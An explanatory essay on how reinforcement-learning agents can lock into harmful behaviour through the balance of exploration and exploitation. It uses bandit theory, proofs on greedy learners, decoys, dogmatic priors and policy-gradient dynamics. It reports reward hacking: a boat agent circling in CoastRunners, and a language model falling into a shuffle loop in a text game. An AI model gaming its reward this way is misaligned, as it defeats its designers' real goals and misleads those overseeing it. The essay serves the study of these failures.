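# Exploration versus exploitation as a safety concern: how reward-seeking agents lock in harmful behaviour that once paid

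## What exploration and exploitation mean, and how a harmful habit can persist

Reinforcement learning trains a program by reward. The program acts, receives a score, and changes so that actions that scored well become more likely. At each step it can repeat the action that has scored best so far, which is exploitation, or try one whose value is still uncertain, which is exploration. The balance between the two affects how fast the program learns, how much damage it does while learning, and whether it ever stops a harmful behaviour that earned reward early on.

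OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) described a program that the company had trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people try to finish the course quickly, but the game gives points only for hitting targets along the way. The program found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing each pass to catch them as they reappeared. Although the boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track, its score was on average 20 percent higher than that of human players.

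### The basic terms

The program that steers the boat is an *agent*, meaning that it chooses actions. Its *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, and training changes the policy. The *observed reward* is the score the agent trains on, here the game's points. The *true objective* is what the designers want, here a fast finish. OpenAI's researchers had assumed that an agent with a high score would also race well. *Reward hacking* is when an agent earns high observed reward in a way that defeats the true objective.

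The multi-armed bandit is the simplest setting for studying exploration. It is named after a gambler who faces several slot machines that look alike but pay differently. In the basic version described in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), an algorithm has a fixed list of actions, called arms, and a fixed number of rounds. Each round it picks one arm and sees only that arm's reward, which varies randomly around an average the algorithm doesn't know. An algorithm that always picks the first arm therefore cannot find out whether the second is better. The original application was the medical trial, where a doctor who gives every patient the drug that has done best so far may never discover a better one, but can only keep testing by giving some patients the worse drug.

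*Regret* measures both mistakes as the total reward lost compared with always taking the best action. For two arms with average rewards $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, *Exploration and Persuasion* (2024) defines the regret of a single round as $\max(\mu_1, \mu_2) - \mathbb{E}[r_t]$, the better arm's average minus the reward the algorithm can expect in that round. Total regret is the sum over all rounds. If the arms have average rewards of 8 and 6, an agent that settles on the worse arm loses an average of 2 per round for as long as it runs, while an agent that keeps picking at random long after it has enough evidence loses an average of 1. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (1996) concluded that an agent should explore more the longer the game will last, because an early mistake then loses more reward.

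*Lock-in* occurs when a behaviour persists because past reward has made it so likely that the agent rarely or never tries anything else. This happens to people too. On 5 and 6 February 2014, a strike closed 171 of the London Underground's 270 stations for at least part of the time, and many commuters had to find another way to work. Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2015, *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*) used travel-card records to compare individual commuters' routes before and after the strike. Some commuters never returned to their old route, though all stations were open again on the 7th. The Spectator's *The Wiki Man* reported that they made up 5 percent of those who had been forced to change. Their choice suggests that the new route was better, though it had been available before the strike. In this example, the commuter is the agent, the habitual route is the policy, a short and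 comfortable journey is the reward, and the strike is a period of forced exploration.

Larcom and colleagues think the effort of searching is unlikely to explain the old habits, and conclude that people "under-experiment in normal times". Poor information also played a part, since the effect was stronger where the Tube map distorts distances more. It is harder to tell why some commuters went back to their old routes, because well-informed travellers and those acting out of habit would both have done so.

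### Harm from experimenting, and harm from never experimenting

Exploring means acting without knowing what will follow, and outside a video game the result can be an injury or a wreck. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) listed *safe exploration* as one of five research problems. The problem is how to keep exploratory actions from doing damage that outweighs what the agent learns from them. Their running example was an office-cleaning robot, which should experiment with ways of mopping but should not put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. The common exploration methods of the time had no protection against such damage. Epsilon-greedy takes a random action in some share of steps, and R-max treats untried actions as if they were good ones. Amodei and colleagues also suspected that more sophisticated exploration might be worse, because an agent that consistently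 follows a bad plan can get further into trouble than one that acts at random.

In 2016, engineers often dealt with the problem by hand, for example by programming a robot helicopter to climb whenever it came too close to the ground, whatever its policy recommended. That works if the dangers are few and the designers know them all beforehand. For other cases, the paper suggested learning in simulation, starting from human demonstrations, staying within a region from which the agent can recover, or having a trusted policy or a person check risky actions. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) turned the problem into a small test. A robot on an island must reach a goal without touching the water, and it receives its distance from the water at every step. To pass, it must stay out of the water during training as well as afterwards.

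Exploring too little carries the opposite, less obvious danger that an agent with a harmful habit will never try anything else, so the harm will continue. This observation predates its use in AI safety. In *Exploration and exploitation*, his 1991 paper on how organisations learn, James March warned that systems which only exploit are likely to end up "trapped in suboptimal stable equilibria". Amodei and colleagues similarly remarked of reward hacking that an agent which has found an easy way to get high reward "won't be inclined to stop".

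Penalizing mistakes to make exploration safer can lead an agent to stop exploring and settle into a poor habit. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) describes an experiment with a game called MysteryPath, in which agents fall if they leave the path. Agents lost 1/128 of a point for each step off it. A perfect player never falls, so the penalty did not change the best policy. Even so, the success rate dropped to zero for every type of network in the experiment. The agents stayed where they had found no penalty until time ran out. Their moves were still highly random, so randomness alone did not amount to exploration. A bonus for reaching unfamiliar states brought two of the networks back to success rates of 55 to 60 percent, the level they reached without the penalty. In a second game, which had no penalty-free place to wait, a matching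 penalty caused no collapse.

### Untried alternative, tie and reward error

Whether more exploration would end a harmful habit depends on how much reward the safe action earns. Suppose a program sends delivery vans along one of two roads. School Lane runs past a primary school, and vans on it have 5 near misses with pedestrians per 100 trips. The ring road has none. The observed reward is the number of parcels a van delivers per trip, and near misses do not count towards it. The figures are invented, and only the number of parcels per trip differs from case to case.

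| Case | Reward on School Lane (5 near misses per 100 trips) | Reward on the ring road (no near misses) | What more exploration does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untried alternative | 6 | 8, but the only trip so far gave 2 | Reveals the better road, and the harm ends |
| Tie | 6 | 6 | Gives no reason to switch |
| Reward error | 8 | 6 | Finds the harmful road sooner |

In the *untried alternative*, the ring road is better on both counts, but the only van to take it met a traffic jam, so the road's average is 2. A program that always picks the road with the higher average so far will now send every van down School Lane, and it can't correct its estimate without another trip on the ring road. Three ordinary trips would raise the ring road's average to (2 + 8 + 8 + 8) / 4 = 6.5, above School Lane's 6. If the program picked a road at random on one trip in ten, a van would take the ring road about once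 in twenty trips, and the program would switch after about sixty. Near misses would then fall almost to zero, even though nobody had measured them. Later proofs establish when a learner does and does not get stuck in this way.

In a *tie*, regret is zero on either road, and the vans tend to stay on whichever road did better in the first few trips. A longer trial only confirms that the roads pay the same. Random exploration helps a little by accident. The one-in-ten rule puts 5 percent of trips on the ring road, which cuts near misses from 5 to 4.75 per 100. Moving the remaining trips there requires breaking the tie, which even a very small charge for each near miss would do.

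In a *reward error*, the harmful road really does deliver more parcels, and a program that prefers it has learned its reward correctly. A program that has only ever used the ring road does no harm, because it has explored too little. Regret is also misleading here, since each harmless trip adds 2 to it. The remedy has to come from outside the search for reward, either by correcting the score or by limiting what the agent may do. Constrained reinforcement learning does the latter by keeping a separate measure of harm under a set limit.

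The three cases can look identical from the outside, with every van on School Lane. To tell them apart, someone has to run the safe action often enough to learn its observed reward, which a locked-in agent does not do. One case can also turn into another. Amodei and colleagues described an advertising system that shows popular ads in larger type. If two ads start level and one gets a brief burst of clicks, the larger type brings that ad more clicks, which keep it in larger type, and its passing lead becomes permanent dominance. The system has then turned a tie into a real difference in observed reward.

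The CoastRunners boat's behaviour came from a reward error. According to OpenAI, circling in the lagoon scored more than a player can get by completing the course normally. DeepMind (2020) also classed it as a reward error, because the points for hitting targets had changed the optimal policy from racing to going in circles. An agent that explored better would have reached the lagoon earlier.

Leike and colleagues included a simplified copy of the game among their gridworlds, but unlike the original, it rewards racing and shuffling back and forth equally. The track is a ring of eight squares, four of them marked with arrows. Arrow squares and plain squares alternate, as the version of the board in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) shows. Entering an arrow square clockwise earns 3 points, and every step loses 1. A full lap therefore earns 4 × 3 −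 8 = 4 points in eight steps. Stepping onto one arrow square and back off it earns 3 − 2 = 1 point in two steps, or 4 points in eight. The rewards also arrive in the same order, +2, −1, +2, −1, so a boat that races and one that shuffles on the spot can't be told apart by the observed reward. Exploring for longer could not help an agent that trains on this reward alone. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) saw a language model fall into the shuffle in a text version of the game.

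### When the world changes

A habit can also be harmless when the agent learns it and become harmful later. Suppose School Lane had no school at first. It delivered 8 parcels against the ring road's 6, nobody was at risk, and the program was right to prefer it. Then the school opens and the near misses begin. If vans still deliver 8 parcels, the observed reward stays the same despite the new danger, so there is now a reward error even though the agent has not changed. Amodei and colleagues describe a similar problem with a cleaning robot that moves from a factory to an office and keeps using the harsh cleaning materials that worked well on factory floors. They add that a learning system in unfamiliar conditions may perform badly and still register high confidence.

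An agent can more easily detect a fall in the reward for its usual action than a rise in the reward for an action it doesn't use. If School Lane becomes congested and deliveries drop to 5, the program can detect the drop from its own records, because vans use that road every day. But it won't detect that a new junction has raised the ring road from 6 parcels to 10, because no van goes there. The harmful habit has then become a case of the untried alternative. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* describes several versions of the bandit problem in which rewards drift or jump over time. In those versions, an agent cannot explore only at the start, because its evidence about unused actions becomes outdated.

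### Outcomes that nobody can undo

In the basic bandit problem, a bad choice lowers the reward for one round and doesn't affect the next. Real actions often have more lasting effects. Amodei and colleagues write that a bad one may destroy the agent or trap it in a state it cannot leave.

An agent receives a reward of 6 per round and has 1,000 rounds left. An untried action will either yield 8 every round or fail, and one trial will show which. Success would gain the agent 2 × 1,000 = 2,000. If failure means getting nothing for one round and then returning to the old action, the trial risks 6. It is then worth making even at a 99 percent chance of failure, because the expected gain is 20 and the expected loss is about 6. If failure destroys the agent, the trial risks all 6,000 of its future reward and is worth making only when the chance of failure is below one in four. A longer future doesn't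 change that threshold, because it raises the gain and the loss in the same proportion. The old advice to explore more when the game is long therefore depends on being able to recover from mistakes. The calculation also leaves out harm to other people unless someone has included it in the reward.

The agent also cannot learn the chance of disaster by trial and error, because the first disaster ends the trials. It has to get that knowledge from another source, such as a simulator, a person, or common sense. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gives the example of someone curious about tigers who knows to buy a book about them instead of a tiger. Without such a source, the agent can judge each action by the worst outcome that is still plausible given the evidence, a rule known as pessimism.

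Exploitation can do permanent damage too. In another of the gridworlds by Leike and colleagues, the agent earns its reward for reaching a goal, and a box stands in the way. If the agent takes the short route, it pushes the box down to where it can never retrieve it. If it takes a longer route, it pushes the box aside and could still put it back. The agent observes a higher reward for the short route. A performance score, which the agent does not see, deducts 5 points for a box stuck against a wall and 10 for one in a corner. The gridworld resets after at most 100 steps, which returns the box to its place. Outside a simulation there is usually no reset, so the damage from every repetition remains even after the agent gives up the habit.

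## Proofs that a learner can get stuck, or explore until it is destroyed

The simplest proof of lock-in needs only two actions. Suppose a harmful action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5, a safe action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7, and both otherwise give 0. The agent doesn't know these probabilities. It tries each action once and then follows the greedy rule, always taking the action with the higher average reward so far and breaking ties at random.

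With probability 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, the harmful action earns a reward on its first trial and the safe one does not. The safe action's average is then 0. The harmful action's average will move from 1 towards 0.5 as the agent repeats it, but it can never reach 0 because it always includes the first reward. The agent therefore never tries the safe action again.

| First trial of the harmful action | First trial of the safe action | Probability | What the greedy rule does next |
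|---|---|---|---|
| Pays 1 | Pays 0 | 0.15 | Repeats the harmful action forever |
| Pays 0 | Pays 1 | 0.35 | Repeats the safe action forever |
| Pays 0 | Pays 0 | 0.15 | Alternates at random, then keeps whichever action pays first |
| Pays 1 | Pays 1 | 0.35 | Can still settle on either |

When both first trials fail, the harmful action is the first to earn a reward with probability 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.7) = 5/12. This adds 0.0625 to the 0.15, so more than one run in five ends in permanent harm, even without counting the runs in the last row.

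A locked-in agent earns an average of 0.5 per round when it could earn 0.7, so its regret grows by 0.2 per round, reaching 200 after 1,000 rounds. Theorists call this linear regret and treat it as failure, because the average loss per round never shrinks. They expect a good algorithm to have sublinear regret, meaning that its average loss per round falls towards zero. The greedy rule fails this standard even when averaged over lucky and unlucky runs, because a 21 percent chance of losing 0.2 per round is an expected loss of about 0.04 per round for as long as the agent runs.

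### Why a longer trial period only partly helps

An agent can still get stuck on the harmful action even if it tries each action several times before turning greedy. While it repeats the harmful action, that action's average settles near its true value of 0.5, and the safe action's average stays where the trials left it. If that is below 0.5, the harmful action's average can stay above it forever. With ten trials, the chance that the safe action pays fewer than five times is 4.7 percent, thousands of times greater than the chance that it fails every time, which is 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million. A greedy agent corrects its overestimates by acting on them and seeing the results, but it has no way to correct an underestimate.

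Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023), in *Bandit Social Learning*, proved a general version. Let $N_0$ be the number of initial trials of each action and $\Delta$ the gap between the two average rewards. The probability that the greedy rule never again takes the better action is at least of the order of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{N_0}}\, e^{-O(N_0 \Delta^2)}.$$

If the gap is smaller than about $1/\sqrt{N_0}$, the exponential factor hardly matters, and a hundred times as many trials cut this minimum chance of failure only tenfold. If the gap is larger, the exponential factor dominates and the trials usually identify the better action. In the example the gap is 0.2, so the change comes at a few dozen trials, up to a constant that the theorem doesn't specify.

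The same paper covers agents that deliberately bias their estimates up or down. A pessimistic agent, which rates each action at the bottom of its confidence interval, fails about as often as the plain greedy rule, however mild or strong its pessimism. A rarely tried action has a wide interval, so pessimism makes it look even worse. Optimism helps, and the chance of failure can fall exponentially as optimism increases, but with any fixed amount of optimism, regret still grows linearly. To avoid linear regret, the agent needs optimism proportional to the logarithm of the number of rounds it will run.

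*Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* also analyses a Bayesian version of the greedy rule, in which the agent starts with a prior (a probability distribution over how good each action might be) instead of trials, updates it after every reward, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. If the expected reward under the prior is 0.6 for one action and 0.5 for the other, there is a probability of at least 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 that the agent never tries the second. The theorem covers any prior over rewards between 0 and 1, provided that the prior gives the real probability of each possible pair of average rewards.

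The textbook leaves the proof as an exercise. The first action's expected advantage starts at 0.1, and the agent tries the second action only once that expected advantage has dropped to zero or below. The runs where it never tries the second action must therefore account for the whole 0.1. Since the advantage cannot exceed 1 in any run, those runs must make up at least a tenth of the total. If the prior treats the two actions independently and rules out no range of values, the second action is really better in some of those runs, and expected regret is linear.

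Both papers apply to crowds. A review site that shows every customer the full record and lets them choose is in effect running a greedy algorithm, because each customer wants a good product today and has no reason to experiment for the benefit of later ones. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026) studies crowds in which each person makes several choices in a row and so gains something from experimenting, such as people who prompt an AI system a few times for a task and share what worked. It proves that, for any fixed number of choices per person, there is still a positive probability that the crowd abandons the better of two options after a limited number of tries. This holds whether people care about the total of their results, the best one or the worst one. The proof assumes that every try carries a small penalty and that everyone sees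 the whole history.

### Decoys, and when greed works

In all these examples, trying one action reveals nothing about the other, but in many real problems the rewards of different actions are related. For instance, a shop that sells a song at one price learns something about demand at nearby prices. Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, worked out exactly when the greedy rule fails in such problems, provided the list of possible reward models is finite and contains the true one.

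Their answer depends on what they call a *decoy*. Write $f^*$ for the true model, which gives each action's average reward, and $a^*$ for the best action under it. A decoy is another possible model $f_{\text{dec}}$, with its own best action $a_{\text{dec}}$, such that

$$f_{\text{dec}}(a_{\text{dec}}) = f^*(a_{\text{dec}}) < f^*(a^*).$$

In the opening example, the harmful action has an average reward of 0.5 and the safe one 0.7. A model in which the harmful action averages 0.5 and the safe one 0.3 is a decoy. An agent that adopts it takes the harmful action, receives the 0.5 it expects, and never sees evidence against the model. If the agent knows in advance that the two averages add up to 1.2, it can rule out the decoy, whose averages add up to 0.8. By repeating the harmful action, the agent learns that this action averages 0.5, so the safe one must average 0.7.

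If the true model has no decoy, the greedy rule's regret grows at most logarithmically, whatever data it started with. If there is a decoy and the agent begins with one trial of each action, it has a positive probability of taking the decoy's action forever. In the proof, this happens when the initial trials of the other actions match the decoy's predictions and the average for the decoy's action then stays near its true value forever. These two events are independent because they concern different actions, and each has a positive probability.

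The theorem proves that lock-in can happen, but it doesn't give a useful estimate of how often. Its lower bound on the probability is $e^{-O(K/\Gamma^2)}$, where $K$ is the number of actions and $\Gamma$ is the smallest difference between the decoy and any rival model on an action where they disagree. With two actions and possible average payoffs spaced 0.1 apart, the exponent is a negative constant times 2 / 0.01 = 200, so the bound is practically zero. Yet the learner in the opening example, where payoffs are 0 or 1, locks in more than a fifth of the time.

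Slivkins and colleagues found decoys for almost all problems in several standard families, including those where rewards are a linear function of an action's features and those where similar actions have similar rewards. A greedy agent does better when circumstances vary. In one such setting, each round brings a new user, the agent sees features of each possible match between user and action, and the reward is a weighted sum of those features with fixed weights. If the features vary enough, the data collected under any policy eventually determine all the weights, so the agent also learns about actions it does not take. Even very small variations around a single typical user can be enough. If the features vary in too few directions, there can still be decoys.

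The greedy rule can also succeed when there are very many actions. In one known case, average rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and there are far more actions than the square root of the number of rounds (well over 100 actions for 10,000 rounds). The agent will wrongly give up on some good actions, but it has many others that are nearly as good. Slivkins and colleagues report that some large experiments confirm that exploration is necessary, while the greedy rule does well in others.

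These results define success as low regret, and regret depends only on observed reward. If a hundred actions all earn close to the highest reward and some of them do harm that the reward omits, an agent may settle on a harmful one with almost no regret. The theorems on varied users also guarantee only the highest observed reward, so they don't protect against errors in the reward.

### How standard exploration rules escape, and the price

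Epsilon-greedy, the simplest alternative, follows the greedy rule except in a fraction ε of rounds, when it takes a random action. The delivery program that picked a road at random on one trip in ten used this rule. It lets a locked-in agent eventually learn that the safe action pays more. But with two actions and a fixed ε of 0.1, the agent still takes the harmful action in 5 percent of rounds after it has learned this. That is about 500 harmful actions in 10,000 rounds, and regret still grows linearly, though at 0.01 per round instead of 0.2. If ε shrinks roughly as $t^{-1/3}$, where $t$ is the number of the round, regret grows only as $t^{2/3}$, apart from logarithmic factors.

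A weakness of epsilon-greedy is that its exploration does not depend on what the agent has seen. The algorithm UCB1, short for upper confidence bound, explores where the evidence is thin. It scores each action as its average reward plus a bonus,

$$\bar{\mu}(a) + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln T}{n(a)}},$$

where $\bar{\mu}(a)$ is the average so far, $T$ the total number of rounds and $n(a)$ the number of times the agent has tried the action. It then takes the action with the highest score. Consider the unlucky start of the opening example, with $T$ = 10,000. After one trial each, the harmful action scores 1 + 4.29 = 5.29 and the safe one 0 + 4.29 = 4.29, so the agent repeats the harmful action. With two trials, that action's bonus falls to 3.03 and its score to at most 4.03, even if it pays again. The agent therefore goes back to the safe action in round four, in exactly the situation where the greedy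 rule would never have returned.

Thompson sampling uses randomness to avoid getting stuck. Each round, the agent draws a plausible average reward for every action from its current beliefs and takes the action with the highest draw. It therefore chooses each action with the probability that the action is best, given the evidence. If the agent at first considers all averages between 0 and 1 equally likely, then sees the harmful action succeed once and the safe one fail once, it gives the safe action a 1 in 6 chance of being better and takes it in the next round with that probability.

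UCB1 and Thompson sampling both achieve regret of the order of $\ln T / \Delta$ for a given gap, and no algorithm can do much better across all such problems. In the example, this still allows many harmful actions. The textbook's analysis of UCB1 implies that, with near certainty, the agent takes the worse action no more than about $8 \ln T / \Delta^2$ times, which is roughly 1,840 times in 10,000 rounds. A run a hundred times longer raises this limit only to about 2,760, and typical numbers may be much lower. But the agent never stops taking the worse action completely, because the bonus for an unused action grows relative to the others until the agent tries it again. Losing a sale on each trial is a small loss for what the agent learns, but injuring someone on each trial may be unacceptable even though the regret is nearly optimal.

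Exploration is more dangerous when a single trial can destroy the agent. An agent that takes a disastrous action with a 5 percent chance per round has a chance of 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 percent, of surviving 100 rounds. An epsilon-greedy agent with two actions and ε = 0.1 takes the action it rates lower at exactly that 5 percent rate. Reducing exploration over time delays the disaster but doesn't necessarily prevent it. If the chance is 5 percent in the first round, half that in the second, a third in the third and so on, the agent has a 77 percent chance of surviving 100 rounds and a 49 percent chance of surviving a million. Its chance of survival still falls toward zero, because the chances of disaster add up to infinity. If they shrink fast enough to have a finite sum, the agent may survive forever, but it may also stop exploring before it has learned which action is better.

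### Beliefs that no experience can refute

Outside bandit problems, an agent may never see the same situation twice. The standard theoretical agent for these general environments is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. It gives some prior probability to every computable environment, updates those probabilities from what it observes, and picks the actions with the highest expected future reward. No computer could run it exactly, but it serves as an ideal of a learner that rules out no computable environment in advance and plans perfectly by its own beliefs.

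Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that even this ideal can remain stuck with almost any behaviour. For any policy that a computer could follow, they constructed an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows the policy. After the first departure, the environment gives a reward of 0 forever, a condition they called hell. They then gave this environment a high prior probability and called the result a *dogmatic prior*.

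The proof works because the ordinary world and the world with the hidden hell produce the same observations as long as the agent follows the policy, so its experience never changes their relative weight. In the construction, the agent assigns probability $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ to the world with the hell and $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$ to the ordinary world, where $\varepsilon$ is a small number. On a scale where the best possible future is worth 1, departing from the policy is worth 0 in the world with the hell and at most 1 in the ordinary world. The expected value of departing is therefore at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, which is less than $\varepsilon$, so the agent keeps following the policy if it expects more than $\varepsilon$ from doing so.

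With $\varepsilon$ = 0.1, the agent's belief in hell is 10/11, and it values any departure at no more than 1/11, or about 0.09. It will keep to a policy from which it expects only 0.11, even if an alternative would bring the maximum reward forever. It might try something else only when the expected reward from its current policy falls to about 0.1. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) applied the result to simpler problems, noting that a dogmatic prior can keep AIXI on any bandit action with a nonzero expected reward, or in any loop of states that provides some reward.

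A dogmatic prior resembles a decoy, since both are false models that correctly predict everything the agent will see. A greedy bandit agent adopts its false model only after bad luck in its early trials, whereas a dogmatic agent starts with one that no amount of ordinary experience will correct.

How much this matters in practice depends on where priors come from. Leike and Hutter deliberately chose priors that cause trouble, and the theorem does not show that a reasonable choice would do the same. A trained neural network also does not contain an explicit list of environments with probabilities attached. Still, the result shows that a sufficiently intelligent agent with enough data will not necessarily abandon a bad habit by itself. Leike and Hutter add that extra exploration or optimism can reduce the problem, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) names Thompson sampling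 as one such addition. A dogmatic prior could also hold an agent to a harmless policy, in which case it would be useful rather than dangerous.

A Bayesian agent can stop exploring without such an extreme prior. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example with two actions. One always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, but the agent believes there is a 50 percent chance that it will always give 0. The agent discounts rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step. At the start, it is worth trying the uncertain action, which raises the expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. But if the agent tries that action at step 100 and gets nothing, it becomes 102/103 sure that the action will always give 0. Another try is then worth at most about 0.455, less than the 0.5 from the familiar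 action. The agent therefore acts correctly on its beliefs when it stops trying the uncertain action for good, even if that action would have started to give 1 at step 200.

### The theorem that curiosity killed the cat

Cohen and colleagues then considered the opposite demand. Suppose designers want a guarantee that the agent will eventually behave as well as possible, whichever computable environment it is in. The formal name for this is *strong asymptotic optimality*. If $V^*_\nu$ is the best value the agent could achieve from its present position in environment $\nu$, and $V^\pi_\nu$ is the value of its actual policy, the difference must go to zero with probability 1:

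$$V^*_\nu(h_{<t}) - V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t}) \to 0 \quad \text{for every computable } \nu,$$

where $h_{<t}$ is everything that has happened before time $t$. This is a weaker demand than sublinear regret, because it compares the agent only with what is still possible. An agent that has fallen into an inescapable pit satisfies it, since nobody else could do better from the bottom of the pit.

The theorem also assumes that, in the true environment, the value available to the agent never approaches the maximum. This assumption is called No Heaven. Rewards may occasionally be perfect, but no course of action can keep them near-perfect forever. Under that assumption, for any event, an agent with strong asymptotic optimality will with probability 1 either cause the event or reach a point where it is inaccessible. "Inaccessible" means roughly that the agent no longer gets recurring, recognizable opportunities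 to bring the event about with at least some fixed probability.

The title comes from choosing the agent's destruction as the event. Either the agent destroys itself, or it loses the ability to do so. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, reasoning that an advanced agent in the real world that can't even destroy itself must have lost much of its power to act. They concede that this description doesn't suit a chess program.

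The proof first establishes that the agent must keep trying every course of action. Suppose it meets a certain situation infinitely often but tries one course of action there only five times. A second environment could be identical to the real one until the sixth try, and then give maximum reward forever. This environment is computable, so the guarantee has to cover it. The agent would have exactly the same experience in it, because it never makes the sixth try. But it would be passing up maximum reward every time the situation recurred, so its value would never approach the best possible, which contradicts the guarantee. The same argument rules out stopping after any finite number of tries.

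If the agent keeps trying something that has at least a 5 percent chance of destroying it each time, its chance of surviving $n$ attempts is at most 0.95ⁿ, which goes to zero as $n$ grows. Ordinary experience can't refute the hypothetical heaven here or Leike and Hutter's hell, but the two have opposite effects. An agent that takes the threat of hell seriously enough never leaves its habit, whereas one that may never dismiss the promise of heaven has to test every habit it could have.

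The result also holds under a weaker guarantee, *weak asymptotic optimality*, which requires the gap to vanish only on average over time. The agent still either causes any given event or loses regular access to it. Simple exploration rules don't easily meet either guarantee. Epsilon-greedy with ε = 1/t may miss features of the world that appear ever more rarely, and upper confidence bounds have no obvious extension to such general environments. Cohen and colleagues discuss three agents that meet one of the two guarantees, including a version of Thompson sampling that acts on one sampled environment for a long stretch at a time. All three try everything, whether or not No Heaven holds.

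For real systems, the theorem's most important condition is that the agent must be guaranteed to become optimal in every computable environment. No deployed system meets this condition, and designers can avoid the result by not requiring it. The theorem doesn't cover an agent that considers "the sixth try leads to heaven" too far-fetched to test. As a child, one of the paper's authors wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested it, and it bothered him that he might be missing out. By the theorem's standard he failed to explore, but anyone would want a machine to do the same.

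The theorem also puts no limit on how long disaster takes. Disaster comes with probability 1, but the agent may come to explore so rarely that none happens within any period that matters. The theorem also assumes that the environment never restarts. A program that learns to drive in a simulator can restart after every crash, so the danger returns only if it keeps exploring after deployment.

In other ways the result is broader than its title suggests, because the event need not be the agent's own destruction. It could be an injury to a person or the loss of a data archive, and the agent will cause it sooner or later if it keeps having opportunities to. Designers would want such events to be inaccessible to the agent, and they can sometimes arrange this in advance. For example, a cleaning robot can be allowed to try everything else if its mop cannot reach the electrical outlet. If designers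 cannot foresee the danger, the theorem implies that an agent exploring by itself cannot both stay safe and keep the full guarantee.

Much of the earlier theory avoided this conflict by assuming that the agent can get from any state to any other, so every mistake is reversible. Cohen and colleagues argue that such work may have misled researchers about dangerous environments, because the assumption rules out irreversible mistakes. They propose giving up the guarantee of optimality and letting a mentor do the exploring. They also regard AIXI's tendency to stop exploring as reasonable in a world with traps, although that tendency also allows a bad habit to last.

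## Proofs that training on reward strengthens what a model already does

A bandit algorithm keeps an estimate of each action's reward and uses these estimates to choose. Developers usually train neural networks, including language models, with *policy gradient* methods instead. The agent samples actions from its current policy, and training makes those with above-average reward more likely. The current action probabilities are the only record of past rewards, and they also determine what the agent tries next.

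### The update

In the simplest version, each action $i$ has an adjustable number $\theta_i$, its *logit*. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$\pi_i = \frac{e^{\theta_i}}{\sum_j e^{\theta_j}}.$$

If action $i$ earns reward $r_i$, the average reward under the policy is $\bar{R} = \sum_j \pi_j r_j$. Training moves each logit at a rate equal to its effect on this average. Raising $\theta_i$ raises $\pi_i$ at the rate $\pi_i(1-\pi_i)$ and lowers every other $\pi_j$ at the rate $\pi_i \pi_j$. Multiplying these changes by the rewards and adding them up gives

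$$\frac{d\theta_i}{dt} = \pi_i r_i - \pi_i \sum_j \pi_j r_j = \pi_i\,(r_i - \bar{R}).$$

An action's logit changes at a rate equal to its probability times its *advantage*, which is its reward minus the average reward. A mediocre action that the agent takes often can therefore gain faster than an excellent one that it rarely takes. The changes in all the logits add up to zero.

### How a tie turns into a monopoly

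Suppose a harmful action and a safe one each give a reward of 1, and every other action gives 0. The agent takes the harmful action with probability 0.10 and the safe one with probability 0.05. The average reward is 0.15, so both actions have an advantage of 0.85. The harmful action's logit rises at a rate of 0.10 × 0.85 = 0.085, and the safe one's at 0.05 × 0.85 = 0.0425. The harmful action's lead over the safe one therefore grows, even though both give the same reward.

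Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, proved that this continues for as long as training does. If two actions share the highest reward and one starts out more likely, the ratio of their probabilities keeps growing, provided that some other action pays less. Their proof tracks $v_i = e^{-\theta_i}$, which shrinks as the logit grows. Substituting this into the update gives

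$$\frac{dv_i}{dt} = -\frac{r_i - \bar{R}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_j e^{\theta_j}.$$

The right-hand side is the same for any two actions with equal rewards, so the difference between their $v$ values never changes. In the example, logits of ln 0.10 and ln 0.05 give starting values of 10 for the harmful action and 20 for the safe one. Because the difference stays at 10, the ratio of the harmful action's probability to the safe one's is $1 + 10/v_{\text{harmful}}$, which grows without limit as $v_{\text{harmful}}$ falls towards zero.

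| Attempts that earn the reward | Harmful action | Safe action | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 10% | 5% | 2.0 |
| 50% | 38% | 12% | 3.2 |
| 90% | 79% | 11% | 7.2 |
| 99% | 95% | 4% | 21.5 |

The safe action gains at first, while it and the harmful action are both displacing failures, and then loses ground although it always earns full reward. Barzdukas and colleagues left open whether the runner-up eventually disappears, and in this example the runner-up, the safe action, does. They proved that the logits of lower-reward actions fall without limit. Since all the logit changes add up to zero, the sum of the two tied logits must rise without limit. The safe action's $v$ cannot drop below 10, which caps its logit, so the harmful action's logit must rise without limit.

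A safe action that started ahead would win in the same way. The outcome depends on what the model already tended to do when training on reward began, which for a language model depends on its earlier training. The research group Geodesic built a toy model of this in July 2026. One of its examples is a coding task that a model could complete while "happy" or "distressed" for the same reward.

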